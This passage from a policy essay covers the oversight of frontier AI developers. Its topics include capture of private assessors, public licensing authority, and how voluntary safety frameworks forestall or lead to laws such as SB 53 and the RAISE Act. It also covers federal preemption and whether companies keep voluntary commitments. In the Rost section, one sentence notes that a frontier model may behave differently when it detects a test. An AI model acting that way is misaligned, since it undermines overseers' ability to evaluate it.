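The main objection to all these designs is capture, which happens when those being supervised come to control their supervisor. It can happen without bribery, because a regulator may depend on a company for money or information, or its staff may hope to work there one day.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to judge the bonds they wanted to sell, and could take their business elsewhere if an agency was too strict. An IVO that competes for developers' business would face similar pressure. A ban on paying for a favourable result helps only a little, because the IVO will still want the developer to hire it again.

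Anthropic's answer is to assign assessors to developers at random, as Pielemeier and colleagues note. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) offers some evidence for this from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. It compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their pollution auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. The assigned auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories cut their emissions. But other inspectors also rechecked some of the auditors' readings, so random assignment may explain only part of the improvement. Random assignment would also help less in AI if there were only two or three qualified assessors.

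The supply of assessors is in dispute. Freedman and Hadfield think that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, along with cybersecurity and audit firms, already have much of the necessary expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations considers people who can test frontier models properly the scarcest resource. If the Council is right, an industry body may have to recruit from the companies it supervises, and its staff may expect to return to them.

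Public money would reduce the industry's influence, but good engineers and large-scale computing are expensive, and Hassabis expects most of the funding to come from industry. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that developers fund shared testing equipment, but that no AI company's money pay for defining what counts as safe. That seems sensible, because a small change to the definition could save a developer more than a small change elsewhere. A compulsory levy would also be safer than fees that a developer can take elsewhere, though the industry could still lobby to keep the levy low.

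Independent directors are another safeguard. FINRA's rules require its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, although the Council on Foreign Relations warns that even public members can drift from public priorities as their own interests change. Hassabis asks only that the board include independent experts, and Google doesn't say who would have the majority. The Lawfare proposal gives every member company a seat and lets the supervising agency approve the independent directors. If five developers had seats, the board would need six independent directors to outvote them.

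Lawfare answers the objection as a whole by arguing that any regulator can be captured and that technology companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying. A formal body would at least give outsiders a role in the process. But companies could keep lobbying after gaining seats on the board, and they could then press both the private body and the agency supervising it.

An agency veto is the last protection, but it works only if the agency can recognise a bad decision. Supporters want a private body largely because government has too few experts, yet an agency without experts will struggle to judge that body's work. The SEC examines brokers itself, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own inspectors at the plants. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings, but another IVO might carry it out. To copy the two precedents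 properly, the government would need its own testers with access to the models.

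## The case for public authority first

Government testers would give an agency better evidence, but someone would still have to decide how much danger the public should accept. Supporters of public authority want elected legislatures to set that limit, and regulators and courts to enforce it. A developer could be stricter than the law, but it would still have to undergo government tests even if it had passed its own.

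Under such a law, an agency would judge whether the model that explains how to make a virus more contagious was too dangerous to release. The developer could not release a model the agency had blocked, though it could still hold back one the agency had cleared.

Engineers and biologists are the right people to estimate the chance that such a model helps someone start an epidemic. Whether faster drug research justifies that risk is a different kind of question, and many of the people who would fall ill have never been the developer's customers. Ramos argues in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies that profit from their products should not be the only ones deciding how much risk societies accept.

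Supporters also doubt that liability alone is enough. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* explains that the law grants this privilege on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation will address harm to others. No company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so the essay calls for licensing, independent tests before release and a legal power to halt. It adds that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, which gives the company a strong reason not to pause.

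### Tom Wheeler's argument

In *The empty national AI policy framework* (Brookings, March 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Department of Justice, criticised the Trump administration's policy framework for AI. The framework listed harms for Congress to address, but they thought it ignored the people whose decisions had caused those harms. They argued that technology companies chose business models that invaded privacy and spread misinformation, kept the profits and left society with the consequences. If Congress deals only with the harms, the same few executives will remain free to make similar choices.

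Their remedy has four parts:

- Accountability: those who control the essential capabilities of AI answer for the consequences of their decisions.
- Access: other companies can connect to models and cloud services on fair terms, so that they do not need a competitor's permission to build something.
- Agency: competitive markets, working within public rules, decide how AI develops.
- Action: an expert federal agency sets expectations for conduct, with ways to enforce them and to remedy violations.

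Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports that Wheeler favours frameworks that define companies' obligations over industrial-era rules. He does not want this agency to write detailed technical instructions. His approach partly answers the worry that statutes go out of date, since an agency can revise what it expects without waiting for Congress.

Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (September 2026) turned to frontier AI and the need to ensure that developers' decisions serve the public interest. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, he objected that the White House Accord left companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. But he is willing to use what companies offer. When AI executives proposed a shared standards framework to the G7 governments, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make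 it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting it if government and civil society took part and the results were enforceable.

The access part of Wheeler's plan could make the safety part harder to carry out. Cheaper access to models and computing would weaken the largest companies, but it would also give the agency more developers to supervise, some of them less careful. The case for accountability doesn't depend on the access part, since even a single developer in a competitive market could release a dangerous model.

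### How safety measures can weaken regulation

A developer's safety work might also make public rules harder to write or enforce. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) bases its explanation on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of how file-sharing networks got round copyright law. Wu described two ways a company can reduce the burden of a law. The first is avoidance, where the company makes a breach harder to detect or gets the same result through conduct the law does not cover. The second is change, where the company influences the law itself. Wu was thinking mainly of lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that technical safety practices can also influence the law.

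Yew and Judge give encryption as an example of avoidance. Meta made end-to-end encryption the default on Facebook Messenger, citing safety, security and privacy. Only the sender and the recipient can read such messages, so if a prosecutor demands a suspect's messages, Meta has no readable ones to give. Without encryption, it would have to find them and either hand them over or fight the demand in court. The law on such demands has not changed, but complying is easier for Meta and the prosecutor learns less. Users also get real privacy, which Yew and Judge do not dispute.

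When California was considering SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier developers, Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that the "nascency" of evaluation science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 to concentrate on improving the same "nascent" tests. Yew and Judge argue that such tests support voluntary promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability, and make the companies the technical authorities. A legislator who accepts Amodei's argument has to put off prescriptive rules until the science matures, and the companies themselves do most of that science.

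SB 1047 originally proposed a state body that could create and enforce standards for developers. Industry opposed the bill and legislators changed it dramatically, according to CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*. Ordinary lobbying could explain those changes even if the argument about immature tests had no effect. The argument may also have been correct, since developers were still disputing the value of basic tests two years later. Yew and Judge show how a safety measure could weaken regulation but do not measure how often it does.

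### Rost's six questions

Rost offers a way to compare public and private arrangements on the same terms. The six cases are sentencing software in US courts, the FDA's regulation of medical devices, the EU's AI Act, international nuclear inspections (as an analogy), the UK AI Security Institute and developers' voluntary commitments. Rost asks six questions about each:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
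| Legitimacy | Does the arrangement justify its decisions publicly, in terms that those subject to them could reasonably accept? |
| Accountability | Do all three of Bovens's conditions work (information, debate and judgement), with an independent forum and demonstrated enforcement? |
| Corrigibility | Does an outside body have enough authority to correct, constrain or halt the AI system? |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected effectively contest decisions? |
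| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works effectively, with room for self-determination? |
| Institutional resilience | Would the arrangement hold up under stress, without a single point of failure? |

Each answer is rated strong, adequate, strained or failing. "Failing" means the arrangement does not meet the core requirements and has no working mechanism that could meet them.

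Rost considers voluntary commitments the weakest of the six designs. The White House Accord, a later example of such commitments, would do badly on the first two questions. It gives the public no right to see the auditors' findings, so people cannot examine a company's reasons for releasing a model, and each company answers only to its own directors. Rost rates the FDA "strong" on accountability and "adequate" on legitimacy.

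But public control does not guarantee a good rating. Rost calls sentencing software "strained" on both counts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use one such program, COMPAS, although trade secrecy kept the court from verifying its method. Rost thinks forced disclosure would solve most of that problem because the program is a simple statistical model. Disclosure would help less with a frontier model, which may behave differently when it detects a test, and whose inner workings are hard to interpret even with full access.

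Rost cannot tell from only six cases whether oversight of the most capable systems is weak because developers designed it that way or because the systems are so hard to evaluate. A law could repair much of the weakness if the design is at fault, but if the cause is the difficulty of evaluation, a public agency would face it too.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Some developers want part of what Wheeler wants. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic has proposed an agency that could test frontier models and block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic also wants developers to report within 15 days the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It opposes federal preemption of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal.

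OpenAI's plan, set out in a June blueprint, would make CAISI the government's central testing body. The federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews, while every state law would require independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reports. In its comments on the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI's evaluation would be mandatory but that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If CAISI had enough staff to test only two models at a time and five developers each submitted one in the same month, three models might reach the public untested.

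The agency Anthropic proposes would therefore make the final decision on the virus model, while OpenAI's blueprint would leave that decision to the developer. Both companies are asking for regulation, but only Anthropic is asking for a public authority that could overrule it.

Critics suspect the companies of asking for rules that suit them. JD Vance called their pleas for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. In October 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* argued that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they have designed it. The column compares OpenAI's plan with one that the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried supported in 2022, when he asked Congress to have the underfunded Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversee his industry rather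 than the richer and more aggressive SEC. It also questions whether CAISI could be independent, because CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose consortium on AI standards includes virtually every AI company.

The comparison fits OpenAI's plan better than Anthropic's, since a company looking for a weak regulator would be unlikely to ask for one that could block its products. Membership of a consortium is also weak evidence of control, especially since academic institutions belong to it. But large developers could benefit from the agency Anthropic proposes if its procedures were too expensive for smaller rivals.

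Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, would start with laws that companies did not draft. In *Slippery slop*, she notes that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI, and that several judges have let such cases move past the initial stage. She doesn't think these laws are enough, and also suggests mandatory tests and independent supervision.

### Staff, money and access

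Public authority needs officials who can recognise a dangerous model. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* claims that nobody in government can or should try to work out the rules. According to *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), even Wheeler said in 2024 that existing agencies lacked the necessary culture, structure and personnel. He concluded that the country would probably need a new agency.

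Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls CAISI's $15 million budget too small for reliable and systematic assessments. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would spend more than 200 times that amount on AI development each year. Britain gave the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. In 2024 the European Commission planned to employ more than 140 people in its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The British and European figures are older and not directly comparable, since the first is a launch budget and the second includes staff who do not test models.

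Funding would also have to cover computing power. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to advanced chips can do the research needed to hold developers accountable.

A poorly equipped agency could do harm. An adviser to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations warns in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that an inspection by unqualified people may be worse for everyone than no inspection. If such an agency approved a dangerous model, hospitals and banks might rely on the approval and stop asking questions.

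Private bodies offer no proven alternative, though. The Council on Foreign Relations says no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers and thinks government assessments could be faster than building a new private industry of assessors. Congress could also compel a developer to open its systems, which private assessors cannot do, however expert they are. The lack of capacity is therefore a good reason to build up the testers before giving them the power to block, but not to leave the final decision with developers permanently.

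### Political control

The government's conduct in 2026 gives developers reason to fear a powerful regulator. In June, the administration used export controls against Anthropic and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes these case-by-case interventions as a policy with few published standards. Trump's June order called for the review framework to be classified, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense*.

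Officials who can act this way could punish a critic and claim safety as the reason. But these officials acted under existing executive powers, without a licensing law. The Cato Institute (2026) opposes FDA-style approval for AI, yet concedes that such a process gives companies due process and must rest on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency partly for this reason. If the agency refused a company a licence under a statute, the company could demand reasons and challenge the decision in court.

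That protection depends on the rest of the government working. Khan admits that money in politics has distorted Congress, that judges are often lenient with corporate lawbreakers, and that the executive has stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests. An agency in that setting might block a small company's model and approve one from a presidential ally. Fixed terms for its leaders and published reasons for its decisions would make this harder but could not prevent it.

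### Acting before the harm

Public institutions have a poor record of acting first. The October Los Angeles Times column gives several American examples. A court stopped hydraulic gold mining in 1884, after it had devastated the Sacramento Valley. Congress created the SEC five years after the 1929 crash. Doctors identified black lung in coal miners in the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969. Amodei fears that with a similar delay, AI regulation would come too late to be effective.

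In 1938 Congress began requiring drug companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The year before, a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 Americans. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, found its safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly refused to approve it. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

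Kelsey had a law that put the burden of proof on the company, and she could read reports of nerve damage from countries where people were already taking the drug. A reviewer of a new frontier model might have no earlier users to learn from. She could keep the model off the American market, but she could not stop a foreign company from training a similar one. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin argues that no single jurisdiction can limit what capabilities exist, because researchers publish the knowledge and anyone can buy the computing power.

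## Do voluntary safety measures delay law or lead to it?

Legislatures often wait for a disaster before they act, and waiting is easier when companies seem to have a danger under control. Forestalling is voluntary action by firms that lowers the demand for a law. Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, explains in an article for its business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that a company may do more than the law requires so that citizens, activists and politicians think stricter rules are unnecessary.

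Voluntary measures could also lead to a law. Companies try out a practice, legislators see that it works and copy it, and the companies that already follow it have little reason to object. Some may even want the law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) mentions research on firms that adopt costly measures in the hope of triggering tougher rules, which would raise their rivals' costs.

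If voluntary measures mainly delay or prevent law, developers should be most active when a law looks likely, support for the law should fall after they act, and the law should come late or not at all. If the measures mainly lead to law, statutes should soon follow and copy them, with support from the companies that already comply. But both effects can operate on the same law. A company facing a strict bill might welcome a milder one based on its own policy, so the content of a law matters as much as its date.

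### How much a company has to offer

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out the standard economic model of how companies forestall laws through voluntary measures. In the model, people who want a law have to find each other, raise money and follow a bill for months. They will do this only if the law would improve on what companies already do by enough to justify the effort and expense. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily improving just enough that the law is no longer worth campaigning for.

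In a simplified version, suppose a law would require L units of safety, companies volunteer s units, citizens value each unit at b, and organising costs them K. Citizens stay at home if

b × (L − s) ≤ K.

The least that companies can offer is then s = L − K/b.

As an example with invented numbers, a law would require 8 units of safety, citizens value each unit at $10 million, and organising to pass the law would cost them $30 million. To prevent the law, companies need to volunteer 5 units, at a cost of $6 million each, because the other 3 are worth only as much to citizens as organising would cost. People abroad also benefit from safer products, by $10 million per unit in this example, but they have no vote on the law.

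| Invented example, in $ million | Law (8 units) | Voluntary action (5 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' benefit | 80 | 50 |
| Citizens' cost of organising | 30 | 0 |
| Citizens' net gain | 50 | 50 |
| Companies' cost | 48 | 30 |
| Benefit to people abroad | 80 | 50 |

Citizens end up exactly as well off as they would be with the law, because the money they save on organising makes up for the safety they give up. Companies save $18 million. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which nobody loses from such an arrangement, once the costs of influencing policy are counted. In this example, though, people abroad, who would have had the law's protection without paying for the campaign, lose $30 million, more than the companies gain. An epidemic that began with a frontier model would harm many people in that position.

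How much companies volunteer depends on the threat of regulation. If organising cost only $10 million, they would have to offer 7 units, and if it cost $80 million or more, they would not have to offer anything. Maxwell and colleagues tested this pattern with American data on toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to indicate how likely regulation was. Firms cut their releases more when the threat grew. However, customers and employees in places with many conservationists may also want cleaner factories, whatever the legislature does.

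The model fits AI less well than chemicals for two reasons. A factory that has installed a filter is likely to keep it, but a developer can change its safety policy after campaigning stops. If the companies in the example later dropped from 5 units to 2, citizens would have a good reason to organise again, but they would have lost time. Citizens can also measure a factory's emissions more easily than they can judge a model's safeguards, so a developer might get credit for 5 units while providing 3.

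*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models regulators, companies and boycotts together over time, and also finds that the possibility of self-regulation delays action, though it saves administrative costs. When no regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to avoid or end boycotts, which helps activists and harms the companies. Boycotts would be a weaker threat to frontier developers, whose customers have few alternatives.

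### What experiments have found

These models assume that people want a law less once companies have acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* ("Preempt" here means forestall.) Their experiments presented voters, activists and government officials with firms' voluntary environmental programmes. According to Dana and Nadler, the study covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on drastic regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined.

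On these results, how widely developers adopt a measure may matter more than how strict it is. A one-page pledge signed by most of the large American developers, like the White House Accord, could do more to forestall a law than a much stricter policy at a single company.

Later experiments found smaller or opposite effects. Dana and Nadler ran two studies of corporate practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. Announcing that companies had adopted a practice could raise support for a law requiring it, perhaps because the news made people see the issue as one that needed regulation. The effect depended on people's political orientation.

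*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments on environmental, social and governance (ESG) commitments, with more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the US population. In one experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before giving their views on a law requiring deposits on bottles. The pledges made no statistically significant difference to their views on the law. They improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility but did not make the company any better at persuading them to support or oppose the law.

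Kim and colleagues designed the other experiment to make it as likely as possible that voluntary action would forestall regulation. They chose insecticides that harm bees, a subject on which people have weaker opinions and on which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect. Participants read about Walmart's efforts, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. Those who read the material were more likely to think that the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support. The two effects largely cancelled out.

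Kim and colleagues also repeated the test in which a whole industry acts together. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they took in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, which was only marginally significant.

Exposing weak promises doesn't seem to change opinion much either. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults about plastic packaging or car emissions. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, and another read about companies' voluntary efforts. A third read about the same efforts, followed by an accusation that the companies were greenwashing, or exaggerating what they did. Kolcava expected the accusation to raise demand for law, because people who think companies are doing little should see more need for government action. It lowered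 people's faith in self-regulation but barely changed their demand for new laws. People on the political right, whose earlier views the accusation contradicted most, were the most likely to change their minds.

If this also holds for AI, voters won't reliably demand a law to punish a developer for an empty promise. Kolcava concludes that organised campaigns and petitions remain important.

All these experiments concern environmental or animal welfare questions, and most measure what ordinary people think just after reading a short text. Few voters will read a developer's safety framework, so voluntary measures are more likely to forestall AI law by influencing legislators and officials, who do read the frameworks and meet the companies' lobbyists. Malhotra and colleagues included officials in their study, but Kim and colleagues say their own study provides little evidence on whether voluntary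 efforts make companies more credible when they lobby regulators directly.

Surveys give some idea of the public's starting views on AI regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between packages of rules. On average, they preferred government to private authority and safety to innovation. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, but trust in technology firms made no significant difference. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) did find that people who trusted AI companies wanted less regulation, but the link between trust and support for stronger rules disappeared after controlling for how dangerous people thought AI was.

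Perceived danger therefore seems to matter more than trust. A developer's safety work could reduce demand for law by making AI seem less dangerous, but a framework that discusses biological weapons could just as easily alarm people.

### From company policy to legal duty

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By the end of September 2025, versions of this practice had entered European and Californian law.

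The European Union had passed its AI Act before most developers had a safety framework. The Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it leaves most of the method to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a framework, sends it to the Commission's AI Office, and reports on each model before releasing it. The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it set in advance.

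Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they must meet their duties under the AI Act either way. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law, SB 53, is the clearest case of private practice leading to a statute. In its findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Since January 2026 the law has applied to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the main duties falling on those that also earn more than $500 million a year. A large developer must:

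- publish a framework that explains how it sets risk thresholds, applies safeguards and protects its model weights
- follow that framework
- publish a report on each new frontier model
- tell the state about serious safety incidents
- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how it manages them.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, whereas voluntary commitments have no such penalty. Large developers must also now have a framework.

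New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely and omits the ban. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same approach but adds outside audits.

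| Text | Main duty | Maximum fine | Could an authority act because the company's framework was too weak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Follow a safety protocol, hire an auditor, and release no model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | Yes, by suing over the risk |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Follow a safety protocol and deploy no model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes, by suing over the risk |
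| SB 53, California | Publish and follow a framework, and report incidents | $1 million per violation | Only if it left out something the law requires |
| RAISE Act as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Only if it left out something the law requires |
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Yes |

The main weakness of California's approach is that a company can rewrite the safety framework it has to follow. Suppose a developer's framework rules out releasing any model that gives step-by-step help with making a virus more contagious, and tests show that its new model does so. Releasing the model would break the law. But the developer could first narrow the rule to cover only help that goes "substantially beyond published research", decide that the model's help does not, and release it. SB 53 would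 require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general could sue if the justification was false, but not simply because the new rule was too lax.

In the EU, by contrast, the Commission could still argue that the developer had failed to reduce a systemic risk. Under SB 1047, a California court could have decided whether the risk was unreasonable.

The duty to publish still has some value, because a developer that weakened its threshold just before a release would leave a dated record, and journalists, investors and legislators could ask why. The $1 million fine adds less. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and the largest developers earn many times more.

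SB 53 is also weaker than the Seoul promise in one respect. It requires a developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but not to promise to stop if the safeguards fail. A developer can include such a promise in its framework, and would then have to keep the promise until it changed the framework.

Voluntary frameworks did lead to law in the United States, but the law was mild. Strict bills in California and New York would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous, but the laws that replaced them leave that judgement to the developer. The forestalling model would predict this outcome if legislators settled for the 5 units that companies already offered when they could have required 8, but ordinary lobbying would also produce it. New York was also under federal pressure, because Hochul signed its law about a week after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge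 state AI laws.

### Voluntary action as a reason not to legislate

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 is weaker evidence that voluntary measures delay law than it might seem. Developers had cited their own early work on tests to argue against prescriptive laws, but Newsom gave different reasons in his veto message. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller models might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He agreed that the state needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences.

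Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report recommended more transparency and outside verification. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The veto therefore delayed a California law by a year and helped remove its strictest rule, though voluntary frameworks were at most part of the cause.

The White House Accord better fits the view that voluntary measures forestall law, since Vance presented it as an alternative to regulation. But Trump had opposed state AI laws long before the companies signed, so the Accord can't have caused his opposition, though it gave him an answer to people who wanted a law.

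The Trump administration has opposed even laws that require little more than what developers already do. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, which would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents and let whistleblowers sue. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, even though developers' own frameworks had shown that its central requirement was workable.

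There is little sign that voluntary measures have calmed voters. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The poll question doesn't separate fears about dangerous models from anger about data centres, but AI had become a major election issue after more than three years of developers' promises to the White House.

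### Federal preemption in December 2026

Federal preemption, which lets a federal law override state laws on the same subject, could undo much of what the states have done. It differs from forestalling because the state law may already exist, and because companies need Congress or a court to remove it. But the two could work together if Congress passed a mild law based on company frameworks and let it override stricter state laws. Developers would then be protected from stricter rules in all 50 states.

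As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law. The main attempts have been:

- **July 2025:** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **December 2025:** Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
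- **March 2026:** The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **June 2026:** Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze.
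- **July 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.
- **July 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as a separate bill drawn from the June draft.

Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither a president nor the FTC can cancel a state law (*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). An executive order can direct the Justice Department to sue, but a judge would have to find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

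But a state may change its law before a judge decides. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced the act in May 2026, before any ruling. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado may have had other reasons to rewrite its law, but the administration got a milder law without having to prove its legal theory in court.

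The argument for preemption rests mainly on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would bring in more tax. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. At a panel on 1 December, the group's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more concrete example: some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but also restrict the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

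Frontier safety laws have created less of this problem so far because New York copied California, so a developer can write one framework and publish it in both states. Costs would rise if states set different thresholds or required different tests, and Schruers fears that small companies would suffer most. But SB 53 places its main duties only on large developers, so laws like it should affect smaller ones less.

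Fiefia told the same panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He rejected a three-year freeze, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

The FRONTIER Act has moved towards Butler's position. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would override state laws that protect people less than the federal law does but keep those that protect them more. She had not released the full text by the end of November. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported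 that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

A federal floor would allow a state to restore the rule that SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act contained, if courts accepted that the state law was more protective. That could be hard to decide if a state required faster incident reports than Congress did but left out an audit that Congress required. A court that compared the laws as a whole could strike down the state's version, while one that compared them duty by duty could keep the state's faster deadline and also apply the federal audit requirement.

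The present Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will have the votes to pass a federal floor in the House, but they may need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate and would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Unless Trump or enough Republicans accept the floor, state laws will remain in force, and the Justice Department can keep challenging them one by one.

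## Are voluntary safety promises kept, and who can enforce them?

California requires large AI developers to follow their own written safety frameworks, but most other safety promises have no legal force, so anyone who relies on them needs to know whether companies keep them. A company can also let people down without breaking a promise, by wording it so loosely that almost any conduct satisfies it or by rewriting it before it becomes expensive to keep.

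### The 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises, which seven of them made in July 2023 and the other nine over the following year. They broke each promise down into practices and gave each company credit for those it had publicly shown it followed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest on security for model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 companies scored nothing.

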